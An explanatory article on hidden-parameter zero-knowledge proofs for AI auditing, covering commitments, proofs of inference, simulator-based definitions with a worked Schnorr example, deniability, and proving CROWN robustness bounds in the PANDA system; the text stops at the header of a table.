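# What a zero-knowledge proof of AI safety reveals to an outside verifier

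## What is a hidden-parameter proof of safety?

A hidden-parameter proof of safety is a cryptographic proof that an AI model, or one of its outputs, meets a stated condition. An outsider can check the proof without seeing the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers set by training. Together with the architecture (the number, kinds and sizes of the network's layers and how they connect), the parameters determine what the model does. The method uses zero-knowledge proofs, which cryptographers invented in the 1980s and began to adapt to neural networks around 2020. It can prove only conditions that someone has written down exactly, such as an error rate below 5% on a fixed set of test cases, and "the model is safe" is too vague to qualify.

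The demand for such proofs comes from people who want evidence that a model behaves acceptably but often have only the developer's word for it, such as a regulator, a hospital buying a diagnostic model or a customer with a rejected insurance claim. Outsiders can sometimes test a model through its public interface, though this is expensive. But South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, point out that many models with serious effects on people, including résumé screeners and internal police systems, have no such interface.

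Publishing the parameters would let anyone run whatever test they liked, but owners have reasons to refuse. The parameters are a commercial asset. Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Certified but Private* that releasing them can also leak information about the training data and enable white-box attacks, which an adversary designs with full access to the model's internals. Their example is a hospital whose model predicts a patient's risk level from reported symptoms. Releasing that model's parameters might expose patients' health records and violate HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. For the largest language models, another worry is what other people would do with them.

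A company could let an auditor inspect its model in confidence, but Garg, Goel and colleagues, in *How can Cryptography help with AI regulation compliance?*, list several problems with this. Companies may not want to show a model even to an auditor, the company under audit pays the auditor, and models change so often that re-auditing them is too expensive. They also point out that an accountant certifies a balance sheet, which is the final product and the same for every reader, whereas an AI auditor certifies a model and the public receives only its answers. The public can't tell whether those answers come from the audited model, and the owner has a motive to substitute another, since a good model may cost more to run than a mediocre one. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, makes the same complaint about current releases, where today's "Model 4.5" and tomorrow's might be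 different models and no outsider could tell.

An outsider therefore needs evidence about a model that stays hidden, and also a link from that model to the one in service.

### The parties and the terms

The model owner, called the prover, makes the proof. Whoever checks it (a regulator, an evaluator, a user) is the verifier. The two first agree on a specification, the precise condition that the model or output must meet.

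A proof's statement is everything public in it, and its witness is the private data that makes the statement true. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a scheme for language models, the statement contains the model's declared architecture, the evaluation texts, the scoring formula, the claimed score and a commitment to the weights. The witness contains the weights and the intermediate values that the network computes on the way to its answers. The architecture is also public in the scheme of Zhong and colleagues. "Hidden-parameter" is the accurate name for these proofs because the verifier may know a good deal about the network's architecture but none of its learned weights.

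A commitment is a short public value that fixes the hidden parameters. The owner computes

$$\mathsf{com} = \mathsf{Commit}(\theta;\rho)$$

where θ stands for the parameters and ρ for freshly drawn random bits, and publishes com. A good commitment scheme is binding, meaning that the owner cannot later find different parameters that fit the same com, and hiding, meaning that com reveals nothing about θ. People often compare it to a sealed envelope. The comparison holds up to a point, but Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, note a difference that matters here: when a zero-knowledge proof refers to the commitment, the owner never has to open the envelope at all. Without a commitment, a proof about hidden parameters would show little more than that some suitable set of parameters exists somewhere.

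The proof itself must have three properties. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement. Soundness means that a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. Auditing schemes usually require a slightly stronger version, knowledge soundness, under which the prover must have a valid witness. Zero knowledge means that the verifier could have produced everything the proof shows without the witness, given only that the statement is true. This protects the owner, because the verifier learns nothing else from the proof. In most practical systems, soundness assumes that a cheating prover lacks the computing power to solve certain problems that cryptographers believe to be infeasible.

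A proof labelled "ZK" may not be zero-knowledge. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) observe in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that people in the blockchain industry often use "ZK" for proofs that are merely succinct, meaning short and quick to check. A succinct proof saves the verifier from repeating a long computation, but it doesn't necessarily hide anything.

### Committing, auditing, serving

An attestation is an accepted proof that a committed model or one of its outputs meets a specification. It is usually one step in a longer sequence. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the sequence with an insurance company that uses a model to approve or deny claims. An auditor wants to know whether the model is accurate, but the company does not want to reveal the model.

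The company first commits to its model by sending the auditor a commitment, com. After that, it cannot change the committed parameters without detection.

Next comes the audit. The auditor has a set S of n past claims, each with a correct decision y, and a maximum error rate t. The company proves in zero knowledge that the parameters behind com satisfy

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\mathbb{1}\left[f_\theta(x)\neq y\right]\;\le\; t$$

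where f_θ(x) is the model's decision on claim x and the bracket counts 1 for each mistake. What comes out is one bit, pass or fail. If the model passes, the auditor can sign com and publish it as the commitment to a certified model. (The timing of the commitment turns out to matter a great deal. A company that sees S before it commits can build a model around the test.)

Once the company is in business, a customer submits a claim x and receives a decision y with a second proof, called a proof of inference. This proof shows that the private model behind the signed commitment produced y from x. The customer needs only the public com to check it and has no contact with the auditor.

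Generating a proof for every answer takes a lot of computation, and South and colleagues suggest two ways to make this more practical. The owner can deliver the answer immediately and the proof seconds or minutes later. Or users can challenge the owner to prove only some answers, chosen at random or because they look suspicious. Each proof covers only one answer, so random challenges give a statistical guarantee about the rest. Suppose the company secretly uses a cheaper model for one answer in ten and customers challenge 50 answers at random. The chance that every challenge misses the substitution is 0.9 to the power 50, or about half a percent. If the company substituted only once in ten thousand answers, 50 challenges would almost certainly miss it.

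### Three statements that are easy to confuse

"The company has a zero-knowledge proof for its AI" can mean at least three things, and they support very different conclusions about safety.

The weakest claim is that an output came from the committed model. In symbols, com = Commit(θ; ρ) and y = f_θ(x). The newest example is FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a language model and then prove that each response came from it. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a user today cannot tell whether a routing service has swapped in another model to save money, or whether an attacker has tampered with the text in transit. FlashProve is a prototype, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times. This kind of proof shows which model an answer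 came from but not whether the answer is good, so a provider can produce a valid proof for every response even if the committed model gives dangerous advice.

A different claim is that an output meets a policy. Here the specification is a test P that the output must pass, P(x, y) = 1. The general framework of Luck and colleagues allows this, since the condition can be any that a general-purpose proof system can handle, but their worked examples are about accuracy, fairness and training. A hypothetical health chatbot, for example, must never recommend more than the licensed daily dose of a drug. If the user can read both the answer and the rule, the user can check the answer directly, and cryptography adds nothing. A zero-knowledge proof is useful when something in the check has to stay hidden. The rule might be a private filter, a second model that scores answers for danger, and the owner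 proves that this answer scored below the limit. Or a regulator might want assurance about answers to patients whose conversations the regulator has no right to read.

A policy proof doesn't have to involve the chatbot's parameters. An answer typed by a pharmacist would pass P just as well. To show both that the certified model wrote the answer and that the answer is within policy, an owner has to prove the two conditions together.

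The third claim is about the model itself, and it has two versions that differ greatly in how much they cover. The first covers a test set, as in the insurance audit. Its specification could also be a fairness condition, for instance that the approval rates for two groups in S differ by no more than a set amount. South and colleagues built attestations of this first kind for a range of small models. The owner publishes a performance figure, a proof that the model achieves it on the named dataset, and a hash of the weights (a short fingerprint). Users can later compare the model that serves them against this hash.

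The other version covers a whole region of inputs. Its standard example is local robustness, which Zhong and colleagues define for a chosen input x₀ and a distance ε as

$$\forall x:\ \lVert x-x_0\rVert<\varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{Classification}(x)=\mathrm{Classification}(x_0)$$

In the hospital example, x₀ would be one patient's description of their symptoms, and the region around it would hold the same description with a typo or a synonym. The model must put all of them at the same risk level. A test set is a finite list, so the owner can prove the result by running the model on each item inside the proof. A region contains far too many inputs for that, so the owner has to prove bounds on the network's output across the whole region. The resulting guarantee covers inputs that nobody has tried, but only those close to one patient's description. It also shows only that the model's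 answers agree with each other, so a model that misjudges x₀ and everything near it in the same way is still locally robust.

Most of the research has gone into the weakest claim. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, sort 30 systems from June 2017 to August 2025 by what they prove. Seventeen prove inference and six prove test results. The other seven prove training, meaning that the parameters came from a declared procedure on committed data, which is a claim about the model's history and not directly about its behaviour. The survey has no category for properties over a region. This distribution probably reflects difficulty and commercial demand more than anyone's view of what safety requires, but a "zero-knowledge proof for AI" is still more likely than not to prove only where an output came from.

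### Where the idea comes from

In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (1985), Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff asked how much knowledge a prover must hand over in proving a theorem, and answered: "Certainly enough to see that T is true, but usually much more." For example, someone who wants to prove that a map has a round trip through every town exactly once will normally show the trip, which also gives it away. They defined a zero-knowledge proof as one that reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement, and found one for a problem in number theory. In *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, a result first presented in 1986, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed that secure encryption would be enough to extend this to every statement in the class NP. These are statements with a witness, such as the round trip, that a computer can check reasonably fast. "These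 hidden parameters make fewer than 5% errors on this list" is such a statement, so the 1986 result already meant that it could in principle be proved without revealing the parameters. The computation required was a separate obstacle. According to Peng and colleagues, the first system to prove the output of a neural network was SafetyNets in 2017, which hid nothing because the verifier supplied the model. Proofs that hid the parameters followed for decision trees and image-recognition networks in 2020 and 2021, and for language models with up to 13 billion parameters in 2024.

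The usual promise for all these systems is that the verifier learns only that the specification is met. This requires two properties. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing more, so the hospital's customer gets no patient records or weights and can work out nothing about them beyond what the public statement already implies. Soundness means that when the proof passes, the parameters behind the commitment really do meet the specification, and the owner has not convinced the verifier of a weaker fact that resembles it. Either property can fail while the other holds. An owner who hands over the weights gives a sound proof but reveals everything, while one who asks to be taken at their word reveals nothing but gives no proof.

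## What does "zero knowledge" promise about what the verifier learns?

Learning "nothing more" is hard to define because nobody can list everything a clever auditor might work out from a proof. Goldwasser and colleagues instead compared the verifier with someone who never meets the prover and has to make up the whole conversation alone.

### The simulator

A verifier's view is everything it sees during the proof, meaning the messages in both directions and its own random choices. A simulator is an efficient procedure that gets the public statement but not the witness, and has to produce a view that looks real. A proof is zero-knowledge if for every efficient verifier V* there is a simulator Sim such that, for every true statement s with witness w,

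$$\mathrm{View}_{V^*}\big[P(s,w)\leftrightarrow V^*(s,\mathsf{aux})\big]\;\approx\;\mathrm{Sim}(s,\mathsf{aux})$$

The left side is what V* sees when it interacts with the real prover P, and the right side is what the simulator produces on its own. Both are probability distributions because all the parties make random choices. The symbol ≈ means that no test can tell the two apart, and aux is anything the verifier knew beforehand. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the statement's length. The star on V* means that the verifier may run any program, including one that breaks the rules.

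In the insurance audit, the simulator would have to use the commitment, the past claims and the maximum error rate to produce an audit record that nobody could distinguish from the real one.

Pass's *On Deniability in the Common Reference String and Random Oracle Model* explains why this amounts to learning nothing more. Knowledge here means the ability to perform a task. Suppose that after the audit the auditor can predict the company's decisions on new claims with 90% accuracy. The auditor could have skipped the audit, run the simulator and applied the same prediction method to its output. The method must do about as well there, because a difference in its success rate would distinguish real views from simulated ones. So the auditor could have reached about 90% without the company's help, perhaps by using public knowledge that the company approves nine claims in ten.

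*Knowledge and Security* (2013) points out that zero knowledge compares two scenarios, one in which the verifier talks to the prover and one in which it makes the conversation up. The more familiar kind of confidentiality instead requires that an observer cannot tell which of many possible secrets is the actual one. The paper also ties zero knowledge closely to computation. A verifier with unlimited time might be able to recover the weights from the public commitment, and the definition allows this as long as the proof doesn't make recovering them any easier.

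### Schnorr's protocol in small numbers

A simulator for a neural network would fill a book, but Schnorr's protocol shows the same idea in a page of arithmetic. It is the opening example in Damgård's *On Σ-protocols* (2010). The prover wants to show that it knows a secret exponent.

All multiplication is modulo p = 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 is kept. The powers of g = 2 are 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12, 1 and then repeat. The cycle has eleven numbers, so exponents work modulo 11. The prover's secret is w = 7 and the public value is h = 2⁷ = 13. Anyone can find w by looking along the list, but nobody knows a practical way to find it on an ordinary computer when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

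A run has three messages:

1. The prover picks a random r, here 4, and sends a = 2⁴ = 16.
2. The verifier picks a random challenge e between 0 and 7, here 3.
3. The prover replies with z = r + ew = 4 + 3·7 = 25, which is 3 modulo 11.

The verifier accepts if g^z equals a·h^e:

$$2^3 = 8,\qquad 16\cdot 13^3 \equiv 16\cdot 12 = 192 \equiv 8 \pmod{23}$$

The simulator has to produce such a run without the 7. It works backwards, picking the challenge e = 3 and the response z = 3 at random and then solving the verifier's equation for the first message:

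$$a = g^{z}h^{-e} = 8\cdot 12^{-1} \equiv 8\cdot 2 = 16 \pmod{23}$$

(The inverse of 12 is 2, because 12·2 = 24, which leaves remainder 1.) The result is again the transcript 16, 3, 3. An honest run can begin with any of 11 first messages and continue with any of 8 challenges, and each of these 88 combinations has exactly one correct response. The simulator chooses among 11 responses and 8 challenges, and produces the same 88 transcripts with the same probability of 1/88 each.

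Although anyone can write a perfect transcript, a live run convinces the verifier because the prover must send a before seeing e. Someone without the secret can use the simulator's trick to prepare for only one challenge, and so passes one time in eight. They would pass ten runs in a row about once in a billion attempts, and real systems use challenges so long that a single run is enough.

The verifier also gains something besides the truth of the statement. Every number on the list is some power of 2, so "13 has an exponent" is true and hardly needs a proof. What the run shows is that the prover *knows* the exponent, which is the knowledge soundness that auditing schemes usually require. Damgård gives the standard definition: a prover knows a secret if an efficient procedure, allowed to rewind the prover and run it again, can pull the secret out. Suppose the procedure gets the response 3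 to challenge 3, rewinds the prover to the moment after it sent 16, and asks challenge 5 instead. The response is 4 + 5·7 = 39, or 6 modulo 11. Then

$$w = \frac{z-z'}{e-e'} = \frac{3-6}{3-5} = \frac{3}{2} \equiv 3\cdot 6 = 18 \equiv 7 \pmod{11}$$

A real verifier can't rewind the prover, so it can't do this. But if faulty software used r = 4 for two different runs, the verifier could compute the secret with the same formula.

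A model audit relies heavily on the assurance of knowledge. Some commitment schemes hide the parameters so thoroughly that any set of parameters would fit the published value with the right random bits. The statement "there are parameters behind com that pass the test" is then true of almost any com, as long as some model can pass. The proof is meaningful because the commitment is binding and the company must hold both parameters that pass and the matching random bits.

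### How closely a simulation must match

Goldwasser and colleagues made ≈ precise by imagining a judge who receives samples from either the real or the simulated source and has to say which. In perfect zero knowledge, the two distributions are identical, so the judge can only guess. The Schnorr example with an honest verifier is one such case.

Statistical zero knowledge allows a difference too small to notice. One example compares a source of random strings of a given length with a second source that never produces the all-zeros string and produces the all-ones string twice as often. At 128 bits, even a judge with unlimited computing power would need an astronomical number of samples to tell the two sources apart.

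Computational zero knowledge assumes that the judge's computing power is limited too. Such a judge can't tell encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1, although a judge with unlimited time could break the encryption. Goldwasser and colleagues considered this version "totally adequate in the real world", and it is what people normally mean by zero knowledge without an adjective.

For statements as general as those in a model audit, a designer can't expect to avoid computational assumptions. If every statement in NP had a statistical zero-knowledge proof that was sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power, a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory would be false. So either the secrecy or the soundness normally depends on some problem being hard to solve. The choice matters because secrecy may have to last longer than soundness. ZKProof (2022), a reference work from a community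 standards effort, points out that a verifier may check a proof today and have no further need for soundness, while an attacker can store the transcript and attack it once quantum computers arrive. An owner whose weights will still be valuable in fifteen years has reason to prefer unconditional secrecy and accept soundness that depends on what a cheating prover could compute at the time of the audit.

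### Verifiers who cheat, remember or talk to several provers

The verifier's random choices belong in the view because a message that is harmless alone can reveal a secret when combined with them. In an example from Goldwasser and colleagues, the verifier picks a secret number, sends its square modulo n, and gets back a randomly chosen square root of that square. Suppose n is 15 and the secret number is 2. The verifier sends 4, whose square roots modulo 15 are 2, 7, 8 and 13, and the prover returns 7. An eavesdropper who sees 4 and 7 could have produced the same pair without the prover by squaring 7. But the verifier also knows the 2, and can subtract it from 7 to get 5, a factor of 15. For a large n, that factor might be what the prover wanted to hide.

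That verifier followed the rules, but a malicious one chooses its messages to extract information. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a protocol in which the verifier sends a series of numbers and the prover tells it which are squares modulo some large number. An honest verifier learns nothing, because it built the numbers itself and already knows the answers. But a cheating verifier can include 42 in the series and learn whether it is a square modulo the large number, which it might have had no practical way to find out.

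Schnorr's protocol has a gap of this kind. A malicious verifier can choose e after looking at a, so the simulator has to guess the challenge in advance and start again whenever it guesses wrong. This takes eight attempts on average if there are eight possible challenges, but with 2¹²⁸ it takes too many to be feasible. Damgård therefore describes the full-sized protocol as zero-knowledge against an honest verifier, but not known to be zero-knowledge against a malicious one. Nobody has shown that a malicious verifier could learn w, but the usual method of proving that it can't doesn't work at this size.

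Luck and colleagues prove secrecy for their auditing scheme against an "honest-but-curious" auditor, who follows the protocol and then studies everything it received. They assume this kind of auditor for simplicity, and the result extends to malicious auditors if the underlying proof system withstands them. Designers often start with the honest-verifier version and strengthen it with standard methods. An owner should still find out which version a product has, because the owner doesn't control the auditor's software.

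Some schemes offer only witness indistinguishability, which means the verifier can't tell which of several valid witnesses the prover used. This would be a poor substitute for zero knowledge here, because if a commitment fits only one set of parameters, the verifier has no alternatives to distinguish between and the guarantee doesn't protect those parameters.

Verifiers also have prior knowledge, written as aux in the definition. It might include a leaked layer of the network, thousands of answers from the public interface, or last year's audit. The simulator receives the same information, so under the definition the proof adds nothing to it. ZKProof's version also lets the attacker choose the statement and the witness, so even an auditor with a stolen copy of the weights could not tell the real proof from a simulated one.

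Goldwasser and colleagues needed aux to prove that a zero-knowledge protocol stays zero-knowledge when the parties repeat it, because each run becomes prior information for the next. This is harder to prove when runs overlap in time, because a verifier with fifty conversations open can hold back its challenge in one until it has read the messages in the others. A simulator that rewinds one conversation may then undo its progress in several more, and the total work can grow unmanageably large. An owner who proves answers to many customers at once needs a protocol designed for concurrent use, or a non-interactive one, which involves no conversation. ZKProof notes that non-interactive proofs greatly reduce the problem.

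### Proofs in a single message

A non-interactive proof is a single message that the owner can publish and anyone can check later. The common way to make one, the Fiat–Shamir transformation, replaces the verifier's random challenge with the output of a hash function, a public procedure that scrambles its input into a short, unpredictable value. In the Schnorr example, the prover would compute e by hashing 13 and 16 together. The prover still can't know the challenge before fixing the first message, even though no verifier is there to enforce that order.

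The ordinary definition makes some such device necessary. Suppose a sound proof consisted of a single message and needed nothing else. The simulator would then be a program that turns any true statement into an acceptable proof. It would have to fail on a false statement, because no acceptable proof of one could be found. Anyone could therefore find out whether a statement was true by running the simulator, without needing a prover.

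To escape this, the simulator needs a power that nobody has in real life. In the common reference string model, everyone uses one public string from a trusted source, and the simulator may make up its own string with a hidden trapdoor. In the random oracle model, cryptographers treat the hash function as a random function, and the simulator may choose some of its outputs. It can pick e = 3 and z = 3, compute a = 16, and declare that 13 and 16 hash to 3. Both models add assumptions. A real hash function is a fixed program, not a random function, and whoever generates a reference string might do so dishonestly. ZKProof lists designs that preserve secrecy even if the string was generated maliciously, which an owner would want if the regulator supplied the string.

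*Gödel in Cryptography* (Ilango, 2025) weakens the definition instead. It constructs "effectively zero-knowledge" proofs for every statement in NP with one message, no setup and perfect soundness, which means that no proof of a false statement exists. The construction draws on Gödel's theorem that some true statements are unprovable. A system may be insecure in the classical sense while nobody can prove that it is, and Ilango argues that such a system is secure for nearly all practical purposes. Scientific American describes the new criterion as just a bit easier to satisfy than zero knowledge. Owners of large models aren't using such proofs yet, but the result shows that something close to zero knowledge is possible despite the old impossibility result.

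### Showing the proof to someone else

Pass was the first to formally examine a side effect of the simulator's extra power. With an ordinary interactive proof, the verifier can run the simulator itself, so a transcript of the proof isn't evidence to anyone else. A sceptic shown the numbers 16, 3, 3 would reply that anyone could have written them. Cryptographers call such a proof deniable. With a non-interactive proof, the verifier can't run the simulator, because it can't choose the reference string or the values of the hash function. The verifier therefore gains a new ability, since it "can simply send the same proof to someone else". The proof still reveals nothing about the witness, but in Pass's view the definition has lost part of its original meaning.

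Interaction doesn't guarantee deniability either. As ZKProof explains, a verifier can secretly compute its challenges by hashing the prover's earlier messages, and afterwards show that it could not have rigged them. The record is also evidence if the prover signs and timestamps its messages. A third party who supplies the verifier's challenges during a live run may also be convinced.

An owner who wants deniability needs a protocol designed to provide it. Pass showed that in the random oracle model, one message is not enough unless the verifier could check the statement unaided, but two messages are always enough. The verifier first sends a puzzle, with a proof that it knows the solution. The prover replies with a proof that *either* the statement is true *or* the prover knows the solution. This convinces the verifier, because it has told nobody the solution. It doesn't convince anyone else,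 because the verifier could have written the reply itself.

A designated-verifier proof uses the same trick in one message, using a public key the regulator has already registered. The company proves that either its model passes or the company knows the regulator's secret key. Damgård shows how to prove an "or" without revealing which half is true. The prover chooses a challenge in advance for the half it can't prove, runs the simulator for that half, and answers the other half honestly. The two challenges must combine into the verifier's challenge, so the prover can choose only one of them freely.

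Specialists have disagreed about whether regulation needs designated-verifier or publicly verifiable proofs. ZKProof (2018) placed regulatory compliance mostly in the designated-verifier model, but said the choice depends on the case. Garg and colleagues want publicly verifiable proofs for AI because someone might coerce the auditor.

For most safety audits, Garg and colleagues have the stronger argument. A regulator that withdraws a model from the market may have to defend the decision in court, where a deniable transcript would be useless because the regulator could have fabricated it. A customer who takes a rejected insurance claim to an ombudsman would have the same problem, as would an agency that wants a foreign counterpart to accept its audit without repeating it. A transferable proof also lets the public check that the regulator did its job.

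Deniability is useful when the proven fact is confidential or unwelcome. A developer might be willing to prove to a security agency that its model exceeds some threshold for dangerous capability, but not if a leaked file would also prove it to the press and competitors. If a designated-verifier proof leaked, it would convince outsiders only as far as they trusted the leaker. If only the regulator needs to be convinced, either kind of proof will do.

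### Where the promise stops

Goldwasser and colleagues wanted a zero-knowledge proof to safely replace a trusted party who truthfully tells the verifier whether the prover is right. Even that party's "yes" would reveal whatever follows from the claim. The simulator is given the statement, so anything the verifier could deduce from the statement does not count as a leak. If a company proves that its model makes exactly 37 errors on a published list, the number 37 is public, and so is anything a competitor can infer from it about the weights.

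The verifier's view contains only messages and random choices. It does not include how long the company's computer took to write the proof or how much memory it used. An observer who measures these things may learn about the weights even if the protocol's security proof is flawless.

The zero-knowledge property also doesn't depend on how good the specification is. If an auditor sets the maximum error rate at 60%, a model that is wrong more than half the time can pass, and the proof that it passed is still zero-knowledge.

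## How can a model owner prove a property of a whole network without showing its weights?

Local robustness covers a whole region of inputs, so an owner can't prove it by running the hidden model on a list of test cases. The 1986 theorem about NP doesn't guarantee a proof either, because it applies only to statements with a witness that is quick to check. One misclassified neighbour is such a witness that a model is *not* robust, but no one knows of a kind that exists for every robust model, and most complexity theorists doubt that there is one.

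An owner can hope for a certificate that exists for many robust models. Zhong and colleagues take theirs from CROWN, a 2018 method that computes guaranteed limits on a network's output across a region of inputs. Their system, PANDA (August 2026), lets the owner prove that these limits are correct for the committed weights while keeping both the weights and the limits hidden.

### Limits on a small network

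In a feed-forward network, each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants called biases and applies an activation function to each result. A common activation function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Here is a network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons, one output and no biases:

$$z_1=x_1-x_2,\qquad z_2=x_1+x_2,\qquad y=\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)-0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$$

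Here y is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the right one, so the classification is correct as long as y is at most 0. The specification is that y is at most 0 for every input within 0.1 of (1, 0.5) in each coordinate. At the centre, y is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks the range of each number separately. Since x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6, z₁ lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and z₂ between 1.3 and 1.7. The worst combination gives y = 0.7 − 0.5·1.3 = 0.05, so the method fails to certify the network. But no input produces that combination. The only input with z₁ = 0.7 is (1.1, 0.4), where z₂ is 1.5. Interval arithmetic misses this because it ignores that both neurons depend on the same inputs.

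CROWN keeps that fact by writing its limits as formulas in x₁ and x₂. Both neurons stay positive throughout the region, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and

$$y=(x_1-x_2)-0.5(x_1+x_2)=0.5x_1-1.5x_2\;\le\;0.5\cdot1.1-1.5\cdot0.4=-0.05$$

The specification holds.

Things are less tidy when a neuron's range runs from a negative number l to a positive number u, because ReLU then bends inside the range. CROWN encloses it between two straight lines:

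$$a z\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u}{u-l}(z-l),\qquad a\in\{0,1\}$$

To get an upper limit on y, CROWN uses a neuron's upper line if its coefficient in the formula is positive and its lower line if the coefficient is negative, since multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality. In a deeper network, CROWN starts from the layer being bound, replaces each activation function with a line, substitutes in the previous layer's formula, and repeats this until only the inputs are left. Drawing the lines requires the ranges of all earlier neurons, so CROWN must run the whole procedure for each layer in turn.

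The choice of line can determine whether CROWN certifies a true claim. Suppose the region is centred on (−0.1, 0.15) instead, again with radius 0.1. Now z₁ is always negative and z₂ runs from −0.15 to 0.25. The true output is −0.5·ReLU(z₂), which is never above 0. The usual rule sets a = 1 when u is at least as far from zero as l. This gives a limit of −0.5·(−0.15) = 0.075, so CROWN fails to certify the claim. With a = 0, the limit is exactly 0 and the claim passes.

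### Searching outside the proof and checking inside it

Finding good lines can take a lot of computation, especially for curved activation functions, where CROWN solves an equation by repeated approximation. But the verifier doesn't need to know how the owner found a line, because any line that stays above the activation function over the neuron's range gives a valid upper limit. In PANDA, the owner therefore runs CROWN in ordinary software first and uses the proof only to show that the results are valid.

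The two sides first agree on the centre of the region, its radius, the network's architecture and the specification. The specification has the form **C**f(x) ≤ **u**, where f(x) is the list of class scores and each row of the matrix **C** subtracts the correct class's score from a rival class's score. The owner then rounds the model's numbers to integers, as most proof systems require, runs CROWN, and commits to the weights and to a transcript of the run, which contains every range, line and intermediate formula. The owner must then prove that all these hidden numbers are consistent with each other, and PANDA uses two kinds of proof for most of this.

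One kind handles matrix arithmetic. In the small network, CROWN multiplies the output weights (1, −0.5) by the first layer's matrix, whose rows are (1, −1) and (1, 1), and gets (0.5, −1.5). The owner has to convince the verifier of this without showing any of the numbers. PANDA uses a 2013 protocol by the computer scientist Justin Thaler, which turns lists of numbers into polynomials. The result (0.5, −1.5) becomes the line A(r) = 0.5 − 2r, which equals 0.5 at r = 0 and −1.5 at r = 1. A cheating owner might commit to (0.5, −1.6) instead to get a more favorable limit, which would become 0.5 − 2.1r. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so if the verifier picks r at random from a large enough set, the two lines will almost certainly have different values there and the verifier will detect the change.

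Say the verifier picks r = 3, where A is −5.5. The owner now has to show that the product of the weights also gives −5.5 there. The output weights become B(k) = 1 − 1.5k, and the first layer's matrix, evaluated at r = 3, becomes M(k) = −5 + 6k. The claim is that B(0)M(0) + B(1)M(1) = −5.5. The owner sends the polynomial

$$g(k)=B(k)M(k)=-5+13.5k-9k^2$$

and the verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = −5 − 0.5 = −5.5. To find out whether g is genuine, the verifier picks another random number, say k = 2, where g is −14. The owner then uses the commitments to prove that B(2) = −2 and M(2) = 7, and their product is indeed −14. This is the sum-check protocol, and zkSecurity (2026) describes each of its steps as reducing a claim to a smaller one with one fewer variable. For matrices 1,024 wide, ten such steps replace a sum of 1,024 products.

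The values in this exchange depend on the weights. For instance, B(2) = −2 is an equation about the two output weights, and a few more equations like it would reveal them. To keep the weights secret, the protocol has to mask these values with random numbers. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) notes that GKR, a protocol built on sum-check, hides nothing by itself, but that designers can make it zero-knowledge by adding a suitable commitment scheme.

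The other kind of proof is a lookup, which shows that every number in a hidden list appears in a public table. Proof systems need lookups for comparisons because they calculate with remainders, which have no natural order. For example, −1 and 22 are the same number modulo 23. To prove that a hidden number isn't negative, the owner proves that it appears in the table 0, 1, 2 and so on up to some maximum. To prove that ReLU was evaluated correctly, the owner uses a table of pairs (z, ReLU(z)).

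In the small network, lookups prove that the owner correctly split (0.5, −1.5) into its positive part (0.5, 0) and its negative part (0, −1.5). The owner then combines the positive part with the largest inputs and the negative part with the smallest to get −0.05, and a matrix-arithmetic proof shows that this calculation is correct. A last lookup shows that 0 − (−0.05) is not negative, without revealing the 0.05.

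### Checking a curve without revealing the case

The owner must also prove that the two lines bound the activation function from above and below. This is easy for ReLU. The owner proves that the upper line meets ReLU at both ends of the neuron's range, and since ReLU only bends upwards, it can't rise above the line in between. The lower line must pass through the origin, and its slope a must satisfy a(a − 1) = 0, so a is either 0 or 1.

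Sigmoid and tanh, two older activation functions, are S-shaped curves that bend upwards to the left of zero and downwards to the right. To prove that a line stays above such a curve across a range, PANDA uses the fact from calculus that the line's height above the curve is smallest either at an end of the range or at a point where the line and curve have the same slope. Each curve has any given slope at no more than two points, p to the left of zero and q to the right. Checking the two ends, l and u, together with p and q therefore covers the whole range, which testing a thousand arbitrary points would not.

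The values p and q matter only if they fall inside the range. If the owner stated whether each one lies to the left of the range, to the right of it, or inside it with the line above the curve, the verifier would learn something about the private weights, because l and u come from those weights. The owner would have to make these statements about every hidden neuron for every new input, and PANDA's largest test network has 3,072 hidden neurons. Zero knowledge would not prevent this leak, because it protects only the witness, and the choice of which case to prove would be public.

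Zhong and colleagues therefore rewrote the check so that it has no cases. For an upper line h and activation function σ, the owner always proves that the line is high enough at both ends of the range, and also that

$$\sigma(p)\le h(p)\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0\le (u-q)\,\big(h(q)-\sigma(q)\big)$$

If q is inside the range, u − q is positive and the second condition requires the line to be on or above the curve at q. If q is to the right of the range, u − q is negative and the condition holds when the line is below the curve at q, which is harmless because the line only has to bound the curve inside the range.

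For tanh on the range −1.5 to 0.2, CROWN's upper line joins the two ends of the curve and has a slope of about 0.65. The curve has the same slope at q ≈ 0.68, which is outside the range, and there the line is about 0.08 below the curve. The product is (−0.48)·(−0.08), or about 0.04, so the check passes. On the range −1.5 to 1.5, CROWN uses a line that touches the curve at q ≈ 0.63, inside the range. The product is zero, so the check passes again, and the verifier cannot tell which of the two cases it has checked.

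The new conditions are stricter than necessary. For example, a line far above the whole curve is a valid upper limit, but it fails the second condition whenever q is to the right of the range. However, Zhong and colleagues prove that the lines CROWN chooses always meet the conditions.

For the small network, the verifier's knowledge at the end looks like this:

| | Value | What the verifier gets |
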